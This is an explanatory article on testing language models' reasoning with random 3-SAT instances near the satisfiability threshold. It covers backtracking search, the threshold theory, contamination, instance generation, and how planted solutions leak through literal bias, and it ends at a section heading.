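# Testing language models' reasoning with constraint problems near the satisfiability threshold

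## What is a constraint satisfaction problem, and why test language models with one?

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of a set of variables and a set of conditions on them. The task is to find values for the variables that meet every condition, or to show that no such values exist. In Sudoku, for example, the variables are the 81 cells, each cell takes a digit from 1 to 9, and no digit may repeat in any row, column or box. School timetables and map colorings have the same form. Computer scientists have studied these problems for more than half a century, and some researchers have recently begun giving them to language models, the programs behind chatbots, to test whether a model can reason through a problem that is new to it.

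Much of this work uses Boolean satisfiability (SAT), a constraint problem whose variables can each take only two values, true and false. A literal is either a plain variable, such as x, or a negated one, such as "not x". One or more literals joined by "or" make up a clause, which holds when at least one of them is true, and a formula is a collection of clauses that must all hold. Each clause involves three variables in 3-SAT and two in 2-SAT. An instance is one concrete problem, such as a particular 3-SAT formula.

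### A formula small enough to solve by hand

Take three variables, x, y and z, and write ¬x for "not x". Here is a 3-SAT formula with five clauses:

1. ¬x or y or z
2. ¬x or y or ¬z
3. ¬x or ¬y or z
4. ¬x or ¬y or ¬z
5. x or y or z

Three true/false variables allow eight assignments, and each clause rules out one of them. Clause 1, for example, fails only when x is true and both y and z are false. Clauses 1 to 4 together rule out all four assignments in which x is true, and clause 5 rules out the one in which everything is false. That leaves three assignments that satisfy the formula, including the one in which x is false, y is true and z is false, so the formula is satisfiable.

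Now add three more clauses:

6. x or y or ¬z
7. x or ¬y or z
8. x or ¬y or ¬z

Each of these removes one of the three survivors. Nothing is left, and the formula of eight clauses is unsatisfiable.

An assignment that satisfies every clause is called a witness. Checking one is quick even for a large formula, because it takes at most three lookups per clause to find a true literal, and the check is the same whether the witness was found by method or by luck. A proof that an instance has no solution is called a refutation, and it must exclude every assignment. With three variables, a table of eight rows is enough, but with fifty the table would have more than a million billion rows. Some refutations exclude many assignments at once, but no known kind stays short for every unsatisfiable formula. When a language model produces a witness, a grader can confirm it with a few lines of code. If the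 model only states that there is no solution, the grader can use another program to check whether that is true, but can't learn whether the model had grounds for saying it.

### Backtracking search

Nobody solves large formulas by writing out tables. The classic alternative is backtracking search, which assigns variables one at a time, follows the consequences, and undoes choices that lead to a contradiction. On the formula of five clauses it could run like this:

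- Choose x = true. Clause 5 now holds. Clauses 1 to 4 each lose their literal ¬x and still have two open literals, so nothing follows yet.
- Choose y = true. Clause 3 has only z left, which forces z to be true. But then every literal in clause 4 is false. This is a contradiction.
- Undo y = true and try y = false. Clause 1 forces z to be true, and now clause 2 fails. This is another contradiction.
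- Both values of y have failed, so the fault lies with x. Undo x = true and set x = false. Clauses 1 to 4 hold at once.
- Choose y = true. Clause 5 holds, and z can take either value. The search has found a witness.

On the eight-clause formula, the same procedure also fails under x = false, after two more contradictions. It has no choices left to undo, so it can report that the formula is unsatisfiable. The record of the search is a refutation because every branch ends in a contradiction and the branches together cover all eight assignments. A search that skips a branch can still find a satisfying assignment, but it cannot prove that none exists.

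A solver is a program that decides SAT instances exactly. Modern solvers combine backtracking with clause learning. After the contradiction under x = true and y = true, a solver works out which choices caused it and adds a new clause, "¬x or ¬y", that forbids the combination from then on. This learned clause follows from clauses 3 and 4, because whichever value z has, one of the two needs x or y to be false. The contradiction under y = false yields "¬x or y" in the same way, and the two learned clauses together give "¬x", which settles x for good. Clause learning saves nothing with three variables, but it saves a great deal of work in a large formula, where the same bad combination could turn up in thousands of branches. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow predicts that a recent algorithm, which refutes a long-standing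 conjecture about how slow SAT must be in the worst case, will never beat clause learning in practice.

A solver's conflict count is the number of contradictions it meets during the search. Researchers use it to measure how much work a search takes because, unlike running time, it does not depend on the speed of the computer. It does depend on the solver's choices. The run above met two conflicts, but a solver that happened to try x = false first would have met none. On the unsatisfiable formula, however, plain backtracking meets four conflicts whatever order it follows.

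### Why three literals are harder than two

In 2-SAT, a clause such as "x or y" means that if x is false, y must be true, and if y is false, x must be true. Once a search sets one variable, every clause containing it either is satisfied or forces the value of its other variable, which may force others in turn. If this chain ends without a contradiction, every clause containing an assigned variable is satisfied and the remaining clauses involve only unassigned variables, so the search never has to revisit the choice. If there is a contradiction, the search tries the opposite value, and if that fails too, the formula is unsatisfiable. The search therefore tries at most two values for each variable it chooses, and the work grows modestly with the size of the formula. In a clause with three literals, setting one to false leaves a choice between the other two, and such choices make the search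 tree branch.

Theorists express the difference with NP-completeness. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a witness that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for them all. In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Cook proved that satisfiability is NP-complete by showing how to describe a computation, step by step, as a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the computation ends in "yes". Cook also showed that three literals per clause are enough, because a new variable can split a longer clause into shorter ones, and remarked that the case of two literals is solvable in polynomial time.

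Whether 3-SAT also has a polynomial-time method is the P versus NP question, which remains open in December 2026. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) ranks it as the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). Even if they are right, many 3-SAT formulas are easy, including some very large ones, because the claim concerns only the worst case. A tester who wants hard instances therefore has to know where to find them.

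### Language models and their working

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. It writes by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of working before it answers. Because generating tokens takes time and money, testers set a token budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may produce for one problem. They stop any run that reaches this limit, even if the model hasn't finished.

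There is a theoretical reason to expect that writing out intermediate steps helps language models solve constraint problems. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) reviews proofs about the transformer, the network design behind most language models. A transformer that answers immediately cannot solve even 2-SAT in general, unless two complexity classes that most theorists think are different turn out to be the same. If it can first write correct intermediate steps, and the number of steps can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, it can in principle solve every problem that has a polynomial-time method, including 2-SAT. For 3-SAT, the same theory guarantees success on some instances but not all. These results describe what a transformer could compute with the right internal settings, and experiments are needed to find out whether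 training produces those settings.

### Why not use an ordinary exam?

Testers usually give a model a fixed list of questions with known answers. The list loses value once it is public, because its questions tend to end up in the training text that developers gather from the web. Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies, in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by recall. *M-GATE* (2026), which describes a multilingual benchmark, points out that testers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but can never undo it, and that the risk grows as a test set ages.

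One way to detect whether a model has seen a question before is to hide part of the question and ask the model to fill the gap. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could supply missing answer options from the widely used exam MMLU exactly 57% of the time. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) applied a similar procedure to 1,000 questions, with three attempts at each, and found that models completed far more items from two public exams than from a private question bank. Completing a question from memory is good evidence that the model has seen it, but does not measure how much the exposure raised the model's score.

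Writing new questions helps somewhat, but *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that recent publication alone does not make a test set clean. A fixed list also has a fixed difficulty, as *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (2025) observes, so it becomes too easy as models improve. Both problems are reasons to replace the list with a generator, a program that produces new items on demand and lets the tester adjust their difficulty. An earlier benchmark, NPHardEval, did this with problems at least as hard as the NP-complete ones.

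### The proposal

Random 3-SAT looks like a good candidate for such a generator. A program draws clauses at random until it has as many as the tester wants. Ten variables allow 960 different clauses, and there are more than 10^70 ways to pick 43 of them, so a model has almost certainly never seen a freshly drawn formula. Solving the formula also requires no knowledge of the world, which addresses another complaint from Hazra and colleagues, that popular reasoning tests mix deduction with the retrieval of facts. They adopt the researcher Léon Bottou's definition of reasoning, "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge to answer a new question", and solving a SAT formula requires little besides such manipulation.

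Hazra and colleagues also present the formula without logical notation, as a menu puzzle in which each variable is a dish and each clause is a guest. If x is soup, y is rice and z is beans, the clause "¬x or y or z" becomes a guest who likes rice and beans and dislikes soup. A guest is satisfied if the order includes at least one dish they like or leaves out at least one they dislike. The model must find an order that satisfies every guest or say that none exists.

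Using new formulas is not enough to test reasoning, because a model might do well on them without searching. A formula with few clauses for its number of variables almost always has a solution, and often has many, so a careless guess may find one. A formula with very many clauses almost never has a solution, so a model can guess the answer from the length of the prompt. Hazra and colleagues suspect that language models do this. Random 3-SAT formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable near a ratio of about 4.267 clauses per variable. Near that ratio, length and other surface features help little, and solvers do their longest searches.

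The proposal is to sample new instances near the threshold, so that neither recall nor a shortcut is enough and a model that answers reliably must be doing something like search. This assumes that what is hard for a backtracking solver is also hard for a language model, which the mathematics of SAT cannot establish. The instances that Hazra and colleagues used had at most ten variables, and so at most 1,024 assignments. A solver solves a formula that small almost instantly, whether or not it is near the threshold, while a model has to write out its search in tokens and keep track of every clause as it goes.

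## Where is the satisfiability threshold, and why does search become hardest near it?

The standard method for generating random 3-SAT formulas takes two parameters, the number of variables n and the number of clauses m. To make each clause, a program picks three different variables at random and negates each with probability one half. The clause density is α = m/n, so a formula with 10 variables and 43 clauses has the same density, 4.3, as one with 1,000 variables and 4,300 clauses. Versions of the method differ in details, such as whether a clause may appear twice, but these details do not change the threshold for large formulas.

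Adding a clause can remove solutions but never create one, so random formulas become less likely to be satisfiable as the density rises. A short calculation shows that large formulas almost always become unsatisfiable before the density reaches 5.2.

### The average number of solutions

Take any one assignment and draw a random clause. The assignment violates the clause only if all three literals turn out false, which has probability 1/8, so it satisfies the clause with probability 7/8. It satisfies m independently drawn clauses with probability (7/8)^m. Since there are 2^n assignments, the average number of solutions per formula is

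2^n × (7/8)^m = (2 × (7/8)^α)^n.

The expression inside the outer brackets equals 1 when α = ln 2 / ln(8/7), about 5.19. At higher densities it is below 1, so the average number of solutions shrinks towards zero as n grows. The fraction of satisfiable formulas cannot exceed this average, because each satisfiable formula has at least one solution. Nearly all large formulas with densities above 5.19 are therefore unsatisfiable. Achlioptas and Peres (2003) trace this argument, the first-moment bound, to Franco and Paull in the early 1980s in *The Threshold for Random k-SAT is 2^k ln2*.

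With 10 variables and 43 clauses, the average number of solutions is 1,024 × (7/8)^43, or about 3.3. Some of these formulas have no solutions and others have many, so a typical formula need not have three. If two thirds are satisfiable, for instance, those formulas average about five solutions.

The imbalance becomes extreme in large formulas. At n = 1,000 and a density of 4.5, the average is about 10^40 solutions, yet almost every formula has none. The whole average comes from rare formulas with enormous numbers of solutions. These formulas exist because solutions tend to occur in groups. If ten variables in a solution can take either value, in any combination, without violating a clause, the formula has at least 1,023 other solutions. The satisfiability threshold is the density above which a typical large formula has no solutions, about 4.267 for 3-SAT. At that density, the average for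 1,000 variables is still more than 10^53.

### Frozen variables and clusters

A variable is frozen if it has the same value in every solution of a satisfiable formula. The five-clause formula of the previous section has three solutions, all with x false, so x is frozen while y and z are not. Clause 6 removes the solution in which y is false, so y freezes at true. Clause 7 then leaves only the solution with y and z both true, so z freezes too. Clause 8, "x or ¬y or ¬z", is false in that solution, so the formula becomes unsatisfiable.

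In a formula of any size, a new clause eliminates all remaining solutions exactly when its three variables are all frozen at values that make their literals false. Gamarnik (2026) explains in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* that a random clause does this with probability (f/2n)^3 when f of the n variables are frozen. That is one clause in 8,000 if a tenth of the variables are frozen, and one in 64 if half are.

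Physicists who study disordered magnets describe the solutions of a formula near the threshold as falling into clusters. Solutions within a cluster can be reached from one another by changing a few variables at a time, but moving to another cluster requires changing many at once. Counting clusters instead of solutions corrects the first-moment calculation, because a cluster with 10^40 solutions counts only once. Panchenko (2026), in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*, recounts how an estimate of the number of clusters that survive as clauses are added led to the figure of about 4.267.

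Rigorous evidence for clusters came first for long clauses. Mathematicians showed that when clauses have more than eight literals, "core" assignments exist below the threshold. These are partial assignments that extend to full solutions, and their existence implies clusters. For 3-SAT, *On the Satisfiability Threshold and Clustering of Solutions of Random 3-SAT Formulas* (2007) later proved only that nontrivial cores almost surely disappear by a density of 4.453.

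### From experiments to a proof

Computer scientists saw the transition in experiments long before anyone proved it existed. Achlioptas and Peres credit Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991) and Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) with results suggesting that random k-SAT, the version with k literals per clause, behaves like a physical system changing phase. Mitchell and colleagues generated their clauses as described above and found the hardest formulas close to the density at which half are satisfiable. Crawford and Auton (1996), in *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, call this density the crossover point and measured it using several million formulas.

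In 1992 Chvátal and Reed conjectured that a fixed threshold exists for every k. They and, independently, Goerdt proved this for 2-SAT, where the threshold is exactly 1. For longer clauses, Friedgut showed in 1999 that the probability of satisfiability drops from near one to near zero over a range of densities that narrows as n grows. His result left open whether that range settles at a fixed density or keeps moving as n grows, for example between 4.2 and 4.3.

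Ding, Sly and Sun (2014), in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*, ruled this out for sufficiently long clauses and proved that the threshold is where the physicists had predicted. They did not specify how long the clauses must be, but three literals is far too few. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, point out that one half of the argument, as written, works only when k, the number of literals per clause, is at least 3,269.

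The case k = 3 was settled in 2026. In August, *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT* (Carenini, 2026) improved the best general bound on the width of the transition. A later paper by Carenini tightened the bound enough to prove that a fixed threshold exists for every k ≥ 3. Shortly afterwards, an internal OpenAI model found another proof, which Gamarnik has rewritten for human readers.

The OpenAI proof follows a formula as random clauses arrive one by one, and records how many it can take before it becomes unsatisfiable. Call this number its breaking point. In the case of 3-SAT, the argument runs as follows:

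- Averaged over the whole range of densities, the number of frozen variables is at most of the order of n^(1/3). Since a clause can be fatal only through frozen variables, removing any one clause seldom changes the breaking point by much.
- It follows that breaking points of different formulas with n variables typically differ by at most the order of n^(5/6) clauses. As n grows, this becomes negligible next to the total number of clauses, so the transition is sharp.
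- To show that the transition also stops moving, divide the variables into two groups and replace each clause with one whose variables all come from the same group. This makes the formula less likely to be satisfiable, because the probability of a fatal clause depends on the cube of the frozen fraction. Suppose the groups are equally large and 20% of one is frozen and none of the other. A clause confined to a random group is then fatal with probability 1 in 2,000, against 1 in 8,000 for a clause drawn from all the variables.
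- The typical breaking density for a large formula therefore cannot lie much below the lower of the values for its two parts. A bounded sequence of numbers with this property, and without large downward steps, converges to a limit.

The proof shows that the limit exists but doesn't give its value. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, lists the main steps that lowered the upper bound from 5.191, the first-moment value, to 4.506 and then 4.4898, and proves the new bound of 4.268. In November, Achlioptas and Vorobyev lowered it to 4.26678429403, which agrees with the physicists' prediction to nine decimal places. The highest lower bound that Vorobyev lists is only 3.52. Each lower-bound proof shows that a particular algorithm finds a solution for almost every formula with density up to the bound.

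For 3-SAT, 4.267 is a proved upper bound on the threshold and a very well supported prediction of its value. Panchenko gives an exact formula for the threshold at every k from 3 upwards, but it is not yet known whether the formula's value for 3-SAT equals the predicted one. Panchenko also proves that at any fixed density above the threshold, even the best assignment violates a number of clauses proportional to n, so a large formula would need many clauses removed before it had a solution.

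### Thresholds in other problems

The 2-SAT threshold, α = 1, has a simple explanation. Each clause amounts to two implications, as in the previous section, so m clauses give 2m implications among 2n literals, and each literal implies α others on average. When α is below 1, chains of implications soon die out. Above 1, they can spread through a large part of the formula, and some variables both imply their own negation and are implied by it. The first-moment calculation gives a bound of 2.41 here, much further from the true threshold than in 3-SAT.

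Graph coloring has a similar transition. In 3-coloring, each node of a network receives one of three colors, and nodes joined by an edge must differ. A random edge joins nodes of different colors with probability about 2/3, so a random network with n nodes and m edges has, on average, roughly 3^n × (2/3)^m valid colorings. Above about 2.71 edges per node, large random networks almost never have a valid coloring. As with 3-SAT, this figure is only an upper bound on the true threshold. Gamarnik considers it very plausible that the 2026 methods extend to coloring.

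A sharp threshold alone does not explain the long searches in 3-SAT. Random 2-SAT also has a sharp threshold, but the procedure described in the previous section solves every 2-SAT formula quickly, including those near the threshold.

### Why search effort peaks

Crawford and Auton plotted the percentage of 200-variable formulas that were satisfiable and the work their backtracking solver, Tableau, did on them. The work peaked where the percentage fell from almost 100 to almost 0.

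At low density a formula has many solutions and few frozen variables, so one choice rarely rules out all of them and the search seldom has to backtrack. As the density approaches the threshold, solutions become scarce and an early choice is more likely to contradict all of them. The solver can't detect this at once, because most clauses still have unassigned literals and many partial assignments can be extended a long way before they violate a clause. It may have to rule out thousands of continuations of a bad first choice before it can undo it.

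Just above the threshold there is usually no solution, but a solver can still assign many variables before reaching a contradiction. It has to follow every branch to a contradiction, so the refutation is long. Adding more clauses makes contradictions appear sooner. Suppose a search gives random values to 20 of 200 variables. At a density of 4.267, an average of between five and six clauses will have two false literals and one unassigned literal, which forces the value of the remaining variable. At a density of 10, the average is about 13, and every forced value can force others or cause a conflict. If all branches of a search tree fail after 10 free choices instead of 20, the tree has about a thousand endpoints instead of a million.

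Researchers often call this rise and fall an "easy-hard-easy" pattern. Coarfa, Demopoulos and colleagues (2003) argue in *Random 3-SAT* that the second "easy" is misleading, because it describes what happens when the number of variables stays fixed and the density changes. If the density stays fixed and the formulas grow, backtracking takes exponential time even far above the threshold. One reason is that the record of a failed search is a proof in a system called resolution, which combines pairs of clauses into new ones, much as the solver in the previous section derived "¬x". *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* explains that the search cannot take fewer steps than the shortest such proof. Coarfa and colleagues report that theorists have shown that even the shortest resolution proofs grow exponentially with n when the density is above 5.2.

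Running time grows more slowly with n at higher densities. For one variant of backtracking, Coarfa and colleagues cite an upper bound of roughly 2^(an/α), where a is a constant, so doubling the density halves the exponent. They prefer to call the pattern "easy-hard-less-hard".

Not every known method takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time eventually grows more slowly than c^n for every constant c above 1, and OpenAI announced a similar algorithm at almost the same time. These results matter for theory but make no practical difference to testing. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula of that size.

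### Different solvers have different curves

The satisfiability threshold depends only on the formulas, but the effort curve also depends on the solver. Coarfa and colleagues demonstrated this with three solvers built on different principles. They varied the density from 0 to 15, drew at least 100 formulas for each combination of density and size they studied, and measured how the median running time grew with the number of variables.

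GRASP uses backtracking and learns from its conflicts. Its running time changed from polynomial to exponential growth at a density of about 3.8, which is well below the threshold and in the range where nearly all large formulas are satisfiable. The growth became steeper up to a density of about 4.26 and less steep after that. For CPLEX, a commercial integer optimization program that treats clauses as inequalities, the change from polynomial to exponential growth came near a density of 3.

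CUDD builds a compact diagram of all the solutions, rather than looking for a single one, and then checks whether the diagram is empty. Its time and memory use grew exponentially at every density tested from 0.5 to 15, with no peak near the threshold. The finished diagrams were largest at a density of about 2, where formulas have enormous numbers of solutions. A formula that backtracking solves very easily can therefore take CUDD a lot of time and memory.

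This result weakens the case for the threshold as a universal measure of difficulty. We should expect a peak in difficulty near 4.267 for a program that assigns variables and backtracks, but a language model does not have to work that way.

Not every formula near the threshold is hard. At the crossover, half the formulas are satisfiable, and a solver can find a solution to one of these early by lucky choices. Local search, a family of methods that is often good at finding solutions, starts from a complete random assignment and repeatedly changes the value of a variable, usually one in a violated clause. Mu and Hoos's *On the Empirical Time Complexity of Random 3-SAT at the Phase Transition* tested three local-search solvers near the threshold and found that their median running time grew only polynomially over the sizes tested. This result applies only to satisfiable formulas, because local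 search cannot prove that a formula is unsatisfiable.

Formulas of the same size and density can differ widely in difficulty. Coarfa and colleagues found that formulas very hard for GRASP were common between densities of 3.8 and 4.26, where the mean running time rose far above the median. Crawford and Auton had looked for hard formulas below the crossover and found none. Their hardest formula there was many times easier than the easiest unsatisfiable one near the crossover. The two studies used different solvers, which may explain part of the disagreement. Either way, density predicts the average difficulty of a large batch, but a tester who needs to know how hard a particular formula is has to measure it.

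### The crossover in small formulas

The threshold of 4.267 applies in the limit of very large formulas. In small formulas, the crossover comes at a higher density and the transition is gradual. A formula with three variables, like the previous section's example, is unsatisfiable only if it contains all eight possible clauses. If clauses are drawn at random with repeats allowed, it takes about 19 draws to have an even chance of getting all eight, which is a density of more than 6.

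Crawford and Auton measured the crossover for formulas with 20 to 300 variables, mostly using 10,000 formulas for each data point. They first fitted a straight line, m = 4.24n + 5.55. It was accurate to about one clause, but its small errors followed a pattern, so they replaced it with a curve, which Mu and Hoos, in *Empirical Complexity of Random 3-SAT*, write as

m = 4.258n + 58.26 × n^(−2/3).

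The table compares the two fits with the crossovers that Crawford and Auton give in their text. Densities are in brackets.

| Variables | Clauses at the crossover | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 (6.3) | 18.3 (6.1) | 40.8 (13.6) |
| 10 | not given | 48.0 (4.80) | 55.1 (5.51) |
| 20 | 91 (4.55) | 90.4 (4.52) | 93.1 (4.65) |
| 75 | not given | 323.6 (4.31) | 322.6 (4.30) |
| 200 | 854 (4.27) | 853.6 (4.27) | 853.3 (4.27) |

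The two fits agree at 75 and 200 variables, where the crossover density is already close to 4.267. At ten variables they differ by seven clauses, and the curve, which gives 55, is probably wrong. Ten lies outside the range of the data, and the curve is two clauses too high at 20 variables and more than twice the true value at three. By the first-moment formula, formulas with 10 variables and 55 clauses have 0.66 solutions on average. If half of them were satisfiable, those would average only 1.3 solutions each, which is implausibly few. The straight line comes within a clause of the known values at three and 20 variables, so its value of about 48 clauses, a density of 4.8, is a better estimate. The curve is also slightly off for very large n, where, as Mu and Hoos note, it approaches 4.258 instead of the predicted 4.267.

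The shift matters for tests like that of Hazra and colleagues, whose formulas had at most ten variables. With ten variables and a density of 4.3, clearly more than half of the formulas should be satisfiable, so a model that always answers "satisfiable" would score above 50%. To get an even mix, a tester could draw about 48 clauses per formula instead of 43, or check each formula with a solver and keep equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable ones.

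Because the transition is gradual for small formulas, both satisfiable and unsatisfiable ones occur over a wide range of densities. Crawford and Auton found that as formulas grow, the lower edge of this range stays near a density of 4 while the upper edge moves down towards it. The percentage of satisfiable formulas falls gently with density at 20 variables and steeply at 200.

All these numbers apply to one method of drawing clauses. Crawford and Auton warn that formulas from another source, such as a scheduling problem translated into SAT, are likely to have a crossover at a density with little or no relation to that of random 3-SAT. A tester who changes how the clauses are drawn has to measure the crossover again.

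## How is a test instance generated, and how can an answer be guaranteed without giving it away?

A generator for random 3-SAT tests is a short program built around a solver. It produces each instance in six steps:

1. Choose the number of variables n and a target density α, and round αn to a whole number of clauses m.
2. Draw m random clauses by the standard method.
3. Run a solver on the formula. Store the status, the conflict count and, if the formula is satisfiable, a witness.
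4. Count the solutions. With ten variables a program can try all 1,024 assignments, and for larger formulas there are programs called model counters.
5. Write the formula as text, either as a list of clauses or as a story.
6. Give the text to the model and check the answer by program. Test a proposed assignment against every clause, and compare a claim that no solution exists with the stored status.

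Hazra and colleagues followed most of this procedure. They varied n from 3 to 10 and the density from 1 to 11, and drew 300 formulas for each combination. They used the solver MiniSAT to determine whether each formula was satisfiable and the model counter D4 to count its solutions. This produced 60,000 formulas, and they used a random pool of about 5,000 in their experiments. A tester who skips the solver step because a puzzle looks solvable may ask for a solution that does not exist, as has happened with river-crossing puzzles.

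### Choices that change the test

The first choice is whether to allow repeated clauses, as Hazra and colleagues did. This hardly matters with ten variables and 43 clauses, where about six formulas in ten contain a repeat but on average only one of the 43 clauses is redundant. It matters much more with three variables, because only eight different clauses are possible. If repeats are forbidden, a formula includes all eight at a density of 2.7 and must be unsatisfiable, whereas the crossover with repeats is above 6. Two testers can therefore report the same density for small formulas that differ greatly in how likely they are to be satisfiable.

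The target density must also be chosen carefully, because the crossover in small formulas lies above 4.267. The safest method is to measure the crossover by drawing a few hundred formulas at each number of clauses, solving them, and finding the number at which half are satisfiable.

Even at a fixed density, formulas differ widely in difficulty, and a tester can narrow the spread by keeping only those whose conflict count falls in a chosen band. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, ranks its puzzles by the conflict count of the solver Z3. It is best to filter satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas separately, because near the crossover the unsatisfiable ones usually take solvers more work. A single cutoff would keep mostly those, and a model could score well by always answering "unsatisfiable". The count also depends on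 the solver's choices, so the median of several runs is a better measure than the count from one run.

The text can also introduce errors. Hazra and colleagues used two fixed formats, the menu puzzle and a bare list of numbers in which "¬x or y or z" becomes [-1, 2, 3]. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, turned 2-SAT formulas into stories in two ways. One used fixed sentence patterns such as "either a is on the Blue team or b is on the Red team", from which a program can always recover the clause. In the other, a language model wrote a short paragraph for each clause, and a language model then tried to recover the clause from it. This check succeeded on the first attempt for 95.4% of clauses. Paragraphs that failed were rewritten up to three times, and 3.3% of clauses ended up with a fixed pattern.

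This check misses any misreading that the writer and the checker share. If one clause in a thousand passed the check with the wrong meaning, about 4% of formulas with 43 clauses would contain an error, and a single wrong clause can change whether a formula is satisfiable. Using fixed patterns avoids this problem, though the text is duller.

Grading has to allow for several correct answers. MathConstraint, which covers 39 types of combinatorial problem, inserts the model's proposed solution into the original constraints and runs the solver again, so an answer can be correct without matching the stored witness. Its generator samples the parameters, and the solver then determines whether each instance is satisfiable. In the main release, 69.3% of instances are satisfiable, so a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would score 30.7%.

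### Discarding the unsatisfiable formulas

At the crossover half the formulas have no solution. For these a grader can check only the verdict, the bare answer "unsatisfiable", so a tester who wants to grade witnesses needs a supply of satisfiable formulas. (Matched pairs, one satisfiable and one not, serve a different purpose, which a later section takes up.)

The simplest remedy is rejection sampling, which means drawing formulas as before, solving them, and discarding the unsatisfiable ones. Every satisfiable formula is equally likely to be selected, so the batch has the natural distribution. At the crossover, this takes an average of two draws per formula kept.

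Solving the formulas is the slow step. Barthel, Hartmann and colleagues point out in *Hiding solutions in random satisfiability problems* that generation takes exponential time, and that the hardest formulas to solve are the ones the tester then discards. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore found in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments* that zChaff and Satz, two leading solvers of the early 2000s, could not solve random formulas near the threshold with about 1,000 variables.

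Rejection also fails well above the threshold, no matter which solver is used. The first-moment formula gives an average of 0.00002 solutions for random formulas with 100 variables and a density of 6. Fewer than one in 49,000 of these formulas is satisfiable, so a tester would have to solve at least 49,000 on average to find one.

Neither difficulty affects formulas as small as those of Hazra and colleagues, so rejection sampling is the obvious choice for them. Other methods are useful when the tester wants large or very dense satisfiable formulas, for example to test whether a model answers "unsatisfiable" merely because the prompt is long.

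### Planting a solution, and how it leaks

Planting a solution means choosing an assignment A at random, drawing clauses as usual, and rejecting any clause that A violates. The finished formula must be satisfiable because A satisfies it. The method needs no solver and works at any size and density.

Rejecting the clauses that A violates biases the formula toward A. Suppose A makes every variable true. For any three variables there are eight possible clauses, and A violates only the one with three negations. Of the seven that remain, one has three positive literals, three have two, and three have one. That makes 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 positive literals out of 21, or 4/7. Likewise, for any other planted assignment, each literal agrees with it with probability 4/7, compared with 1/2 in an unbiased formula.

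A solver can exploit this by majority vote, counting how often each variable appears plain and how often negated, then picking the more frequent sign. At a density of 4.27, a variable appears on average in 3 × 4.27, or about 12.8, clauses. On average, 7.3 of these occurrences agree with A and 5.5 disagree, a lead of 1.8 votes with a standard deviation of about 3.6. The majority is therefore right for roughly 70% of the variables. At a density of 20, each variable appears about 60 times and the majority is right for about 87% of them. Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) note in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* that with enough clauses the vote recovers the entire assignment in linear time.

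Near the threshold the vote leaves 30% of the values wrong, but local search can follow the same bias and correct them. Barthel and colleagues ran WalkSAT, a local-search program, on naively planted formulas. Its longest running times grew only as about n^1.58, and it easily solved formulas with 10,000 variables.

A language model could use the bias too. Hazra and colleagues quote a model that started a menu puzzle by counting how many people liked and disliked each dish. Their formulas were not planted, so the counts give no systematic hint of this kind. If the menu had been planted, the counts would point towards the hidden order, and the model would get credit for searching when it had not.

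Planting also makes formulas with more solutions more likely to appear. A formula with 100 solutions can arise from 100 different choices of A, so it is 100 times as likely as a formula with one solution. With 10 variables and 43 clauses, a planted formula has about 7.3 solutions on average, compared with about five under rejection sampling, by the earlier estimate. The extra solutions tend to lie close to A, and a search that follows the majority already moves in that direction.

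How much the leak helps depends on the solver. Achlioptas and colleagues compared planted formulas with ordinary random ones at densities from 20 to 60, using 1,000 to 3,000 variables. zChaff needed 100 to 100,000 times fewer branches on the planted formulas. Satz needed about the same number on both kinds, because it always tries "false" first and never uses the majority.

### Erasing part of a solution

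Another way to guarantee a solution is to start with a complete one and erase part of it. Sudoku setters do this, and so does quasigroup completion with holes, which Achlioptas and colleagues mention as a source of always-satisfiable problems. It starts with a Latin square, an n-by-n grid in which each of n symbols appears once in every row and column. The generator erases some cells, and the solver must refill them. The original square is always a valid answer, but it may not be the only one. For example, suppose the erased cells include the four where two rows cross two columns. If those cells held 1, 2 in one row and 2, 1 in the other, swapping the two pairs gives a second solution.

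A puzzle's difficulty depends on the number of holes and where they are. With few holes, the remaining symbols force nearly every cell, and with very many, the cells can be filled in many ways, so the hard puzzles lie in between. In 2001, Kautz and colleagues made the puzzles harder by spreading the holes evenly over rows and columns. The method still favours puzzles with many solutions, because a puzzle with 100 completions can come from 100 different squares.

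MathConstraint can fix some variables at values taken from a stored solution and show them in the prompt. This preserves satisfiability and usually shortens the search, so it can adjust difficulty without changing the size of the problem.

But completion puzzles have more structure than random 3-SAT and no clause density to vary. A generator that plants solutions in 3-SAT itself has to remove the bias in the literals.

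### Hiding a planted solution in 3-SAT

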